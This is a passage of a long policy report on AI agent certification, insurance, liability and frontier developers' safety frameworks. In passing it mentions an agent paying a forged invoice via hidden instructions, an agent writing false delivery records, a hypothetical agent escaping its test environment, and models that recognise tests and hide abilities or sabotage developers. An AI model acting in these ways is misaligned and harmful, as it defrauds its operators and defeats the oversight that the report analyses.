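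In July 2026, AIUC filed its *Response to Consultation* with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The filing reproduces that month's release of the standard, which has 51 live requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The January version had 49, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The two additions cover agents that leak passwords and other secrets, and agents that write insecure code.

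One reliability requirement fits the invoice agent closely. The company must stop the agent from using its software tools for unauthorised actions, and the suggested controls include a list of approved functions, limits on the number and value of transactions, and a log of every call. The manufacturer's $10,000 cap would count towards this. However, human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control that a company may leave out, and the requirement for ways to intervene while the agent is running is also optional, so a company could apparently earn the certificate without a person approving any payment.

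AIUC-1 differs most from ISO/IEC 42001 in its testing. At least every three months, outside testers have to check how the agent uses its tools, whether it makes things up, and whether it produces harmful or out-of-scope output. They also have to try to manipulate it on the same schedule, for example with hidden instructions. For the invoice agent, a tester might submit a forged invoice that tells the agent to pay a new bank account. If the developer replaced the underlying model, a tester would test the new one within about three months, rather than up to a year later. At 10,000 invoices a month, the agent could still process 30,000 between tests.

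These tests might not catch an agent that edits delivery records, because the testers set their scope from a list of risks that the company draws up. If the manufacturer gave the agent permission to edit the log and never listed false entries as a risk, a tester might check only that the agent stays within its permissions, and the agent would pass.

Very little of the standard covers catastrophic risk. One requirement is that the company "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and another applies the same rule to cyberattacks. Both concern people misusing an agent, and neither specifies quarterly testing by outsiders. The standard addresses agents escaping their operators' control only indirectly, through the requirements to keep an agent within its authorised scope.

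KPMG describes itself as the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that the software company BlackLine announced its certificate on 18 November 2026 and calls itself the first platform for agents in financial operations to earn one. A manufacturer buying an invoice agent could now ask for the certificate, but would need to check which agent, tools and model version it covers.

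### What AIUC gains from a certificate

AIUC has a financial interest at almost every stage. According to a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC first helps the customer fix gaps in its controls and then tests the agent. An outside firm audits the paperwork and the controls, but AIUC decides which firms may do so. AIUC issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it.

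Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this with credit ratings in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that the seller picks its own auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", also decides which of its products to submit.

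AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. The podcast *AIUC-1*, which features the co-founder Rajiv Dattani, argues that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC kept the whole of a $1 million loss, one careless certificate could cancel the profit from many careful ones. But the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a market where outside underwriters take on risk. If they carried most of the loss, AIUC would lose mainly some future business and its reputation, and the rating agencies had reputations to lose too.

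In its filing, AIUC declares a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It adds that a certificate does not guarantee safety and that the institution using the agent stays accountable for it.

On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering. The AICPA publishes the criteria for SOC 2, an examination in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, writes that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI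 systems and agents. Desai calls the offering promising, but she runs Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against its standard.

The two parts complement each other. A SOC 2 accountant can establish who at BlackLine has access to customers' payment data, and the AIUC-1 tests show what an agent does when someone tries to trick it into misusing that access. The accountants also follow professional rules that a start-up cannot write for itself, but those rules do not settle how independent an AI auditor has to be. The White House accord of September 2026 also leaves that question open. AIUC still writes the agent standard and runs the tests.

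The SOC 2 half may change soon. Ten days after the announcement, the AICPA was consulting on new criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The comment period closes on 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### Ordinary policies begin to exclude AI

AIUC offers cover for agents, but many other insurers are moving to withdraw it. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology liability policy might pay for a software error, because nothing in the wording ruled it out. Insurers now want their policies to address AI explicitly. Some add cover, but Fenwick finds exclusions more common.

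The new wording comes mainly from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for American insurers. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) described the office's plan to introduce exclusions for generative AI on 1 January 2026. The exclusions apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures other people, damages their property, or harms them in other ways, such as defamation.

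The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes all three kinds of cover for harm arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the part that includes defamation, and a third form applies to separate policies for a company's products and finished work. The exclusion in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is a single sentence whose reach comes from its definition of "generative artificial intelligence". Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, shows that the term means any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code.

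The invoice agent falls within that definition. If it emailed other suppliers and falsely accused one of fraud, that supplier could sue for defamation, and the manufacturer might have no cover. The exclusion would not affect the original $80,000 loss, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people, not the policyholder's own losses. The manufacturer would need crime or cyber insurance for that, and should check those policies for exclusions too.

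The forms are optional, so each insurer decides whether to use them and for which customers. By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, according to a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has proposed an "absolute" exclusion that goes further than the standard forms. As of late 2026, a company therefore cannot assume that its general policy either covers or excludes AI. Counts of how many policies carry the exclusions are hard to find.

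AI can still be insured when general liability policies exclude it. Insurers began to remove data breaches from those policies in 2014, while a separate market for cyber insurance grew. A company that loses its AI cover has a reason to buy a specialist policy, and the specialist insurer can ask for tests and caps that a general insurer never considered. The danger is that companies will lose their cover and not replace it. They would still be liable for the harm they cause, but a victim could collect only what the company owns.

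### Little data and many claims at once

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. Car insurers have millions of claims, so a few bad estimates hardly matter. Insurers of AI agents have only a short record, and developers change the models every few months, so a claim from 2025 may reveal little about an agent on sale in December 2026. Quarterly tests help because they produce evidence of failure before anyone has lost money. They measure how often an agent takes bad actions under attack, but the insurer still has to guess how often attacks will happen and how much each will cost.

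Insurers can learn almost nothing about the risk of disasters from the past record. If n company-years pass without a disaster, an insurer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 3/n per company. Ruling out probabilities above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 company-years without a disaster. Ten developers would need 300 years to accumulate that many, and they would have to keep building the same kind of model throughout.

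Shared failures can also hurt an insurer, even one that knows the average loss exactly. If it charges each of the 2,000 manufacturers that share a model $20,000 a year, it collects $40 million and expects to pay $32 million in claims. If the losses are independent, yearly claims are usually within $3 million of that amount, and the insurer makes a steady profit. If the losses all come from one shared weakness, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $160 million in a bad one.

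It therefore needs $120 million in reserve on top of the bad year's premiums. If investors want a 10% return on that money, the return adds $12 million a year to the insurer's costs, or $6,000 per customer, and the $20,000 premium no longer covers them. Finding more customers does not help, since 4,000 manufacturers with the same model would lose $320 million. The insurer could instead spread its customers across several models, limit what it pays for any single cause, or exclude AI from its coverage.

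In its filing, AIUC suggests metrics that would reveal this danger early, such as how many institutions rely on the same model, how much money an agent can move and how fast, and how long people need to detect and reverse its mistakes. An insurer that tracked them would have a commercial reason to act on them, at least for the losses it covers.

### Why the worst losses escape

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people and firms too poor to pay what a court orders take too little care and engage too readily in dangerous activities. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since they would be paying to protect victims and not themselves. Shavell's model applies to a driver with no savings, but also to a very rich company if the harm it causes exceeds what it can pay.

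Suppose a firm worth W has a yearly probability p of causing harm L. As in the manufacturer's case, the firm expects to pay p × min(L, W) a year, while society expects to lose p × L. When L is larger than W, society's expected loss is L/W times the firm's. An insurer whose policy has a limit of C expects to pay only p × min(L, C).

A hypothetical developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster and holds an insurance policy with a $100 million limit.

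| Who bears the loss | Expected loss a year | Yearly gain from halving the probability |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| The developer | $50 million | $25 million |
| Society | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The developer's expected loss is a hundredth of society's. The last column, which shows the most each party would sensibly spend to halve the risk, matters more for safety. If a safety programme halved the probability for $200 million a year, society would gain more than twelve times the cost, but the developer would lose $175 million a year on it. The insurer would not pay for even one extra engineer. It also has little reason to investigate the danger closely, since its premium for this risk might be only a few hundred thousand dollars.

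A risk matrix hides such a disaster by scoring it badly. Here, every party could know the right probability and still spend too little.

The gap between society's expected loss and the developer's narrows as the developer grows. If the developer were worth $1 trillion, society's expected loss would be only five times its own. But most of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, which would probably vanish in the disaster, so victims could collect far less than $1 trillion. A start-up that adapts a powerful model may have $10 million and be able to cause much of the same harm.

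The calculation leaves out some motives for care that may be strong. Managers do not want to kill people or die themselves, and a serious accident anywhere could bring regulation that puts a developer out of business. But these motives do not come from liability or insurance, so they do not support the claim that insurance will make developers pay for what they put at risk.

### Charging for near misses

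Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes collecting some of the money in advance. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would apply, for example, if an agent broke out of its test environment and shut down one hospital's computers for a day.

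In the illustrative case, the part of the expected loss that the developer can never pay is p × (L − W), or $4.95 billion a year. If near misses of this kind happen q times a year, each would have to cost the developer

p × (L − W) / q

on top of ordinary compensation. At one near miss every two years, the figure is $9.9 billion. The developer could pay that, and would have a strong reason to avoid the next one.

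This works only if near misses are fairly common. If there were one every twenty years, the damages for each would have to be $99 billion, more than the developer is worth. For the developer to be able to pay, there have to be at least 99 near misses for every disaster. There may be that many before some disasters, such as those caused by a kind of hacking that agents often attempt and usually fail at, but there might be none if a model behaved well until it had a chance to do great harm.

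American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the hospital lost $20 million, that would allow about $180 million, less than 2% of the $9.9 billion. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them to drop that requirement here. Legislation could help with the conduct requirement more easily than with the limit on the amount, which rests on the Constitution.

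A large penalty would also tempt developers to hide near misses, so the proposal needs compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Insurers may not help to enforce the penalty. The package of forms that introduced the AI exclusions also includes one for punitive damages, as PropertyCasualty360 noted. Where insurers use it, the developer pays the whole penalty itself, which preserves the deterrent but gives the insurer no reason to look for the behaviour beforehand.

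No jury can estimate p or L, but this objection is weaker than it seems, because a court that awards only the hospital's $20 million in effect estimates the cost of the risk to everyone else at zero.

### Compulsory cover

Governments already require drivers to carry insurance, and could require the same of AI developers and deployers. This would work well for ordinary harms. A start-up with $2 million in assets whose agent could cause $20 million of damage would have to buy $20 million of cover, and the insurer would account for the full potential loss when setting the premium.

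In Shavell's analysis, compulsory insurance improves safety if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, the customer pays the same premium regardless of care and may become less careful than before, because the insurer now bears the loss. An AIUC-1 test is an attempt to meet this condition for agents. Insurers have no comparable way to get a reliable view of a developer's internal models.

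No realistic insurance requirement is large enough for a $5 trillion disaster. With $10 billion of compulsory cover, the developer and its insurer together could pay $60 billion, and society's expected loss would still be 83 times theirs. The entire American property and casualty insurance industry has a surplus of roughly $1 trillion to pay for every kind of catastrophe. A law that required more cover than any insurer would sell would in effect ban development of the model, and the decision would rest with underwriters who answer to their shareholders.

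Supporters can reply that insurance is useful even if it covers only part of the loss. An insurer with $10 billion at stake would at least send its own experts to examine the developer's safeguards before the model went on sale. But if the annual chance of a full payout were 1 in 1,000, the insurer's expected loss would be $10 million a year, which would pay for a small team but not a serious research programme.

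### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a fraction of the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires each reactor site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that total, and Congress decides what to do for the victims.

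An industry pool of this kind gives rivals a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants. AI developers understand one another's methods better than any insurer does, so a pool might detect dangers that an outside underwriter would miss.

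An AI pool would have weaknesses that the nuclear pool does not. About 95 American reactors share the cost of an accident, whereas perhaps ten developers build models near the frontier. Even if ten firms worth $50 billion each pledged everything they had, the pool would hold $500 billion, a tenth of the losses in the illustrative disaster. The firms would probably also lose value at the same time, since an AI catastrophe would alarm investors in every AI company. Collecting cash beforehand would avoid that problem, but the pool would be much smaller. If members shared losses equally, a reckless developer would pay only a tenth of each claim, so contributions would have to reflect each member's conduct. To judge that conduct, rivals would have to show one another their most valuable secrets.

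The public backstop has a problem too, because operators pay no premium for the cap that leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, roughly ten times what the American pool could pay. A similar arrangement for AI would protect developers from ruin without giving them any new reason to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In nuclear power, a federal regulator makes up for much of this missing incentive by licensing and inspecting every reactor.

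Cristian Trout's "Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI" (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against losses no private insurer could cover, require them to participate, and base each developer's fee on its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in a survey designed to reward honest answers. In the illustrative case, a fair fee for the harm above the developer's own $50 billion is $4.95 billion a year. The developer pays it while it still has money and the disaster is still avoidable. Halving the probability of disaster would save the developer nearly $2.5 billion a year, almost exactly what society would gain.

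This remedy closes the gap more completely on paper than any other here, but it also depends most heavily on the estimate of p. If experts' estimates ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fee could be anything from $495 million to $49.5 billion. The higher figure would bankrupt the developer within about a year, and developers would lobby for the lower one. A government could start with a modest fee and focus on charging careful developers less than careless ones. Even a fee that is too low on average rewards safety if a careful developer pays half as much as a careless one. The government would need a defensible way to tell the two apart, and most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities and their own rules about what to do with the results.

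## Twelve developers' safety frameworks, graded as risk management

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, more companies promised to publish frameworks, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies in total had done so.

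For disasters with no precedent, a framework replaces the risk manager's ranking of risks with a fixed rule. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before continuing.

### From a named danger to a decision

With biological weapons, for example, the developer first names the danger and explains how a model could contribute to it, then sets a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

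A threshold like this is only a description, so specialists have to turn it into a test. They might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. They also have to draw out the model's full ability, because a badly prompted model can look safer than it is.

If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic introduced such safeguards in May 2025. They included programs called classifiers that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

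People then decide whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, staff report the test results and the planned safeguards separately. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

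A framework therefore combines technical evaluation with corporate procedure. Biologists, security experts and engineers find out what the model can do, and executives and directors decide what happens next. Either half can fail by itself. A well-run committee will still approve a dangerous model if the test missed the danger, and finding the danger achieves nothing if the chief executive overrules the result. But the people in this process can at least stop the model's development, which the manufacturer's board could not do.

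### Sixty-five criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from practice in established high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for, including ones not yet on its list. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers the company's safeguards and whether it keeps checking that they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

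Each framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it partly, with few details, gets 25%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three groups of criteria and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed everything. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

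| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
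| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. It would score 54% overall, three times the median.

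The frameworks hardly mention several governance roles that are standard at banks. The median score for having a management risk committee was 0%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% and Meta scored 25%, but no other developer scored above 10%. Eight of the twelve scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

Even the highest-scoring developers had gaps. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves release decisions and also oversees compliance with the company's scaling policy. The three lines model gives those two jobs to separate people, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the officer belonged to. OpenAI got 90% for its board committee and 0% for internal audit. On paper, its directors could demand any report from management but had no internal auditor to check what management told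 them.

The scores for security against theft of model weights show how wording affects a grade. Amazon got the highest score, 74%, for nearly three pages that name encryption standards and describe how staff decide whether the protection is sufficient. xAI got 0% for writing only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". xAI's computers might be better protected than Amazon's, but an auditor could check Amazon's systems against the standards it names and would struggle to show that xAI's sentence was false.

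The study's main limitation is that it graded published documents, not what companies do. A company may manage risk well but write little down, partly because detailed promises can create legal liability, or it may publish a good framework and ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the report that would normally contain them. The scores also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a developer could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass.

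The ranking also depends on what the raters choose to count. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, but a framework is still likely to score well when a rater helped write it.

The weakest group was risk analysis, where even the best passages add up to only 39%. No developer said how likely a disaster of a given size would have to be before it would refuse to go ahead. OpenAI came closer than most. It counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars (the insurer's L), but it did not say what probability of such harm (p) it would accept. Its definition is compatible with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or of 1 in a million.

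No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past them. All twelve scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of danger not already on their lists. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps in governance and analysis have different causes. Risk committees and internal auditors have existed for decades, so a company that lacks them could adopt them. But there may not yet be a known way to calculate an acceptable level of risk for a frontier model, or to show that a safeguard keeps the risk below it. If so, corporate reform could close much of the governance gap quickly, but closing the analysis gap depends on technical research. For example, a risk committee would need a way to measure deception before it could enforce a limit on deceptive behaviour.

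### An internal auditor for a developer

In the same month, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) described what the missing auditors might do. They would work under a chief audit executive who reports to the board. The board would approve the yearly audit plan, so the managers under review could not steer the auditors away from an awkward subject.

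The auditors would work at three levels. They could examine the model, for instance by checking whether a test for dangerous capabilities reflects how the model actually behaves. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce experts and the findings go out of date quickly. They could examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. They could also examine governance, by checking whether the right people made a decision with the right information.

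Governance audits cost the least and their findings last longest, but they may not reflect what is happening in the company. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures in 2017 but still left a known software flaw unfixed, and attackers exploited it. They recommend combining all three levels.

Auditors employed by the developer know the company and can keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the developer has to show it very sensitive material, and the firm may also want to sell the developer consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular jobs, such as testing whether a model would sabotage its developer's work.

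Auditors normally expect to see everything. At a frontier developer, that might include the model weights, which could themselves lead to a catastrophe if leaked. Gomez and colleagues propose monitored rooms with no outside connection, and limits on access time and number of queries. OpenAI set a precedent by giving Apollo Research, an outside testing group, access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If auditors cannot see the technical evidence, they should offer only limited assurance and say why.

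A hypothetical example shows what such an auditor could find. A developer's framework requires a biological weapons test on every model before release. The developer tests a model on 3 March and releases it on 20 March. The auditor gets the test logs and compares digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights. The fingerprints differ because engineers trained the model for another week after the test. The manager who signed the release says the change seemed too small to matter, but nobody recorded that judgment.

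The auditor reports to the board that the company never ran the required test on the model it released. She recommends that the release software block any model whose fingerprint has no test attached. If the board had only asked the manager whether the test had taken place, the manager would have honestly said yes.

An auditor can more easily check whether a test was on time than whether it was any good. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy, which includes an example from 2024. In reviewing its first year under the policy, the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. An auditor could find the delay by checking dates, but finding the weak tests takes someone who knows how to evaluate models. The weak tests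 matter far more, since a dangerous model can pass them. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in both cases, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six.

Gomez and colleagues concede that audits would create security risks, interrupt busy safety teams and raise doubts about independence, and that the best way to staff them is still an open question. Speed is another problem, because annual audits are standard elsewhere but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. They suggest auditing the riskiest areas more often and conducting quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident.

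Their proposal has not been tested at a developer. It would let an internal auditor tell directors that a release broke the rules, but the report would not go beyond the board to the people a catastrophe would harm.

### The rules change in 2026

The scores date from 2025, and some companies were already loosening their commitments during Stelling and colleagues' study. In the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI replaced a promise of outside testing for its safeguards with a statement that it might give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify a release partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. Neither company explained its changes clearly.

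Anthropic's change was larger, and the company explained it at length. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that earned the 34%, the company promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as requiring a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

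Anthropic's duty to delay a model now depends on its competitors. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, in which Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

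Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, the situation many people worried about an AI race fear most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has no duty to.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors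 are blazing ahead".

Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive, and recalls that Anthropic's employees had never described the old policy as depending on other companies. But the old policy was not quite unconditional, since Stelling and colleagues point out that it already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

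Anthropic did add some oversight. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors. The company must also obtain an outside review if a report on a highly capable model omits information readers need to judge the risk. In April the trust gained the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Outsiders now have more information, but they have lost the clearest promise they could hold the company to. If Anthropic were graded again, its marks for transparency might rise, and its 50% for committing to pause would probably fall.

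OpenAI, which came second in the study, also changed its rules. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, both of which the manufacturer used for its invoice agent. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

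By August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too. Its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team behind the framework, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

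In late September, OpenAI proposed a rule that would apply long before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put it into practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls that run from training to release.

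### Would a perfect score make a catastrophe less likely?

A simple calculation shows how much good procedure can achieve. Suppose a share u of the catastrophic risk comes from dangers that the framework does not name. For the rest, the test reveals the danger with probability s, management acts on the result with probability a, and the safeguards then work with probability g. If these are independent, the framework removes this share of the risk:

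(1 − u) × s × a × g

If u is 20%, s is 60%, a is 50% and g is 80%, the framework removes about 19% of the risk. Perfect governance would raise a to 100% and double the benefit to 38%. That is a strong argument for risk committees and auditors, but 62% of the risk would remain. If a better test also raised s to 90%, the framework would remove 58%. Because the terms multiply, better governance and better tests each make the other more valuable, and even perfect governance removes no risk if the test never detects the danger.

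These numbers are made up. The SaferAI study's criteria reward companies for looking for unlisted dangers and for letting outsiders repeat their tests. But the scoring does not judge quality, so full marks would not show that a company does these things well.

The calculation probably overstates how well the frameworks work, because it applies the same detection rate to every dangerous model. A model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities is more dangerous than most and more likely to pass.

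Thresholds can be wrong even if nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but that was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It was right to err in that direction, because missing safeguards could lead to many deaths, which is much worse than the expense and inconvenience of unnecessary ones.

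The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been even harder to define. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. It clarified the wording in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that whatever is holding progress back may continue to do so.

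That may be a reasonable forecast, but it lets AI do much of the research before the threshold applies. The same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so it determines when Anthropic's promises to delay take effect and when Anthropic must obtain an outside review. The policy limits its yearly outside compliance review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step without asking whether the definition was right.

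A perfect score would also apply to only one developer's models. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks, six companies that had promised one in Seoul had not published it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Because attackers can switch to a less protected model, one company's caution reduces the danger of misuse only a little. It reduces the danger of loss of control more, because a developer that stops training a model removes the danger from that model whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's argument from competition is therefore stronger for misuse than for misalignment, although a developer that pauses may lose influence over how others build such systems.

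Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Under its current policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision.

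## Laws that make developers answer for catastrophic risk

Developers that rewrote their own safety frameworks used to answer mainly to critics and customers. Under three laws, they now also answer to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that carry what it calls systemic risk. All three explicitly address catastrophic risk, so they are a good test of the claim that institutional rules neglect unlikely but extreme harms.

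### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

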